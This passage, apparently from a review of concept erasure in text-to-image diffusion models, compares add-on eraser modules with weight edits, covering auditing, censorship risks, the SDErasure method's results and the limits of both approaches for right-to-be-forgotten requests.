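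When someone finds a prompt that defeats an eraser, the developer can retrain that eraser without changing the base model or the other erasers in the library. A developer who had edited the model's weights instead would have to edit them again, risking more damage, or start over from the original model.

An auditor can measure what a module does by generating two pictures from the same prompt and noise, one with the module on and one with it off. Any difference comes from the module. The auditor can also switch adapters off one at a time to find out which of them spoiled a picture. If the developer of an edited model has kept the original, the auditor can compare the two models in the same way, but this comparison cannot separate the effects of several concepts erased together.

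Lu and colleagues warn that someone could misuse concept erasure to suppress culturally or politically significant subjects. A library of modules would make that easier, because a censor could add a subject in a few hours. But the library would also provide a list of suppressed subjects, which has some value because an inspector with access to the system could read it.

The case for leaving weights intact to protect picture quality may weaken as editing methods improve. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues edit the model's behaviour only at the denoising steps that matter most for a given concept, and add loss terms that protect early steps and other concepts. They report effective erasure and a reduction in FID from 9.51 to 6.74. If independent tests confirm such results, weights can be edited without the broad damage that led Lyu and colleagues to leave them alone.

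Privacy rules such as the European Union's "right to be forgotten" are one motive for research on unlearning, but neither add-on modules nor weight edits are a safe way to meet a demand to remove someone from a model. A module can stop a service from generating images of a person, but it deletes nothing from the weights. A weight edit that fine-tuning can reverse has not reliably deleted the person either.
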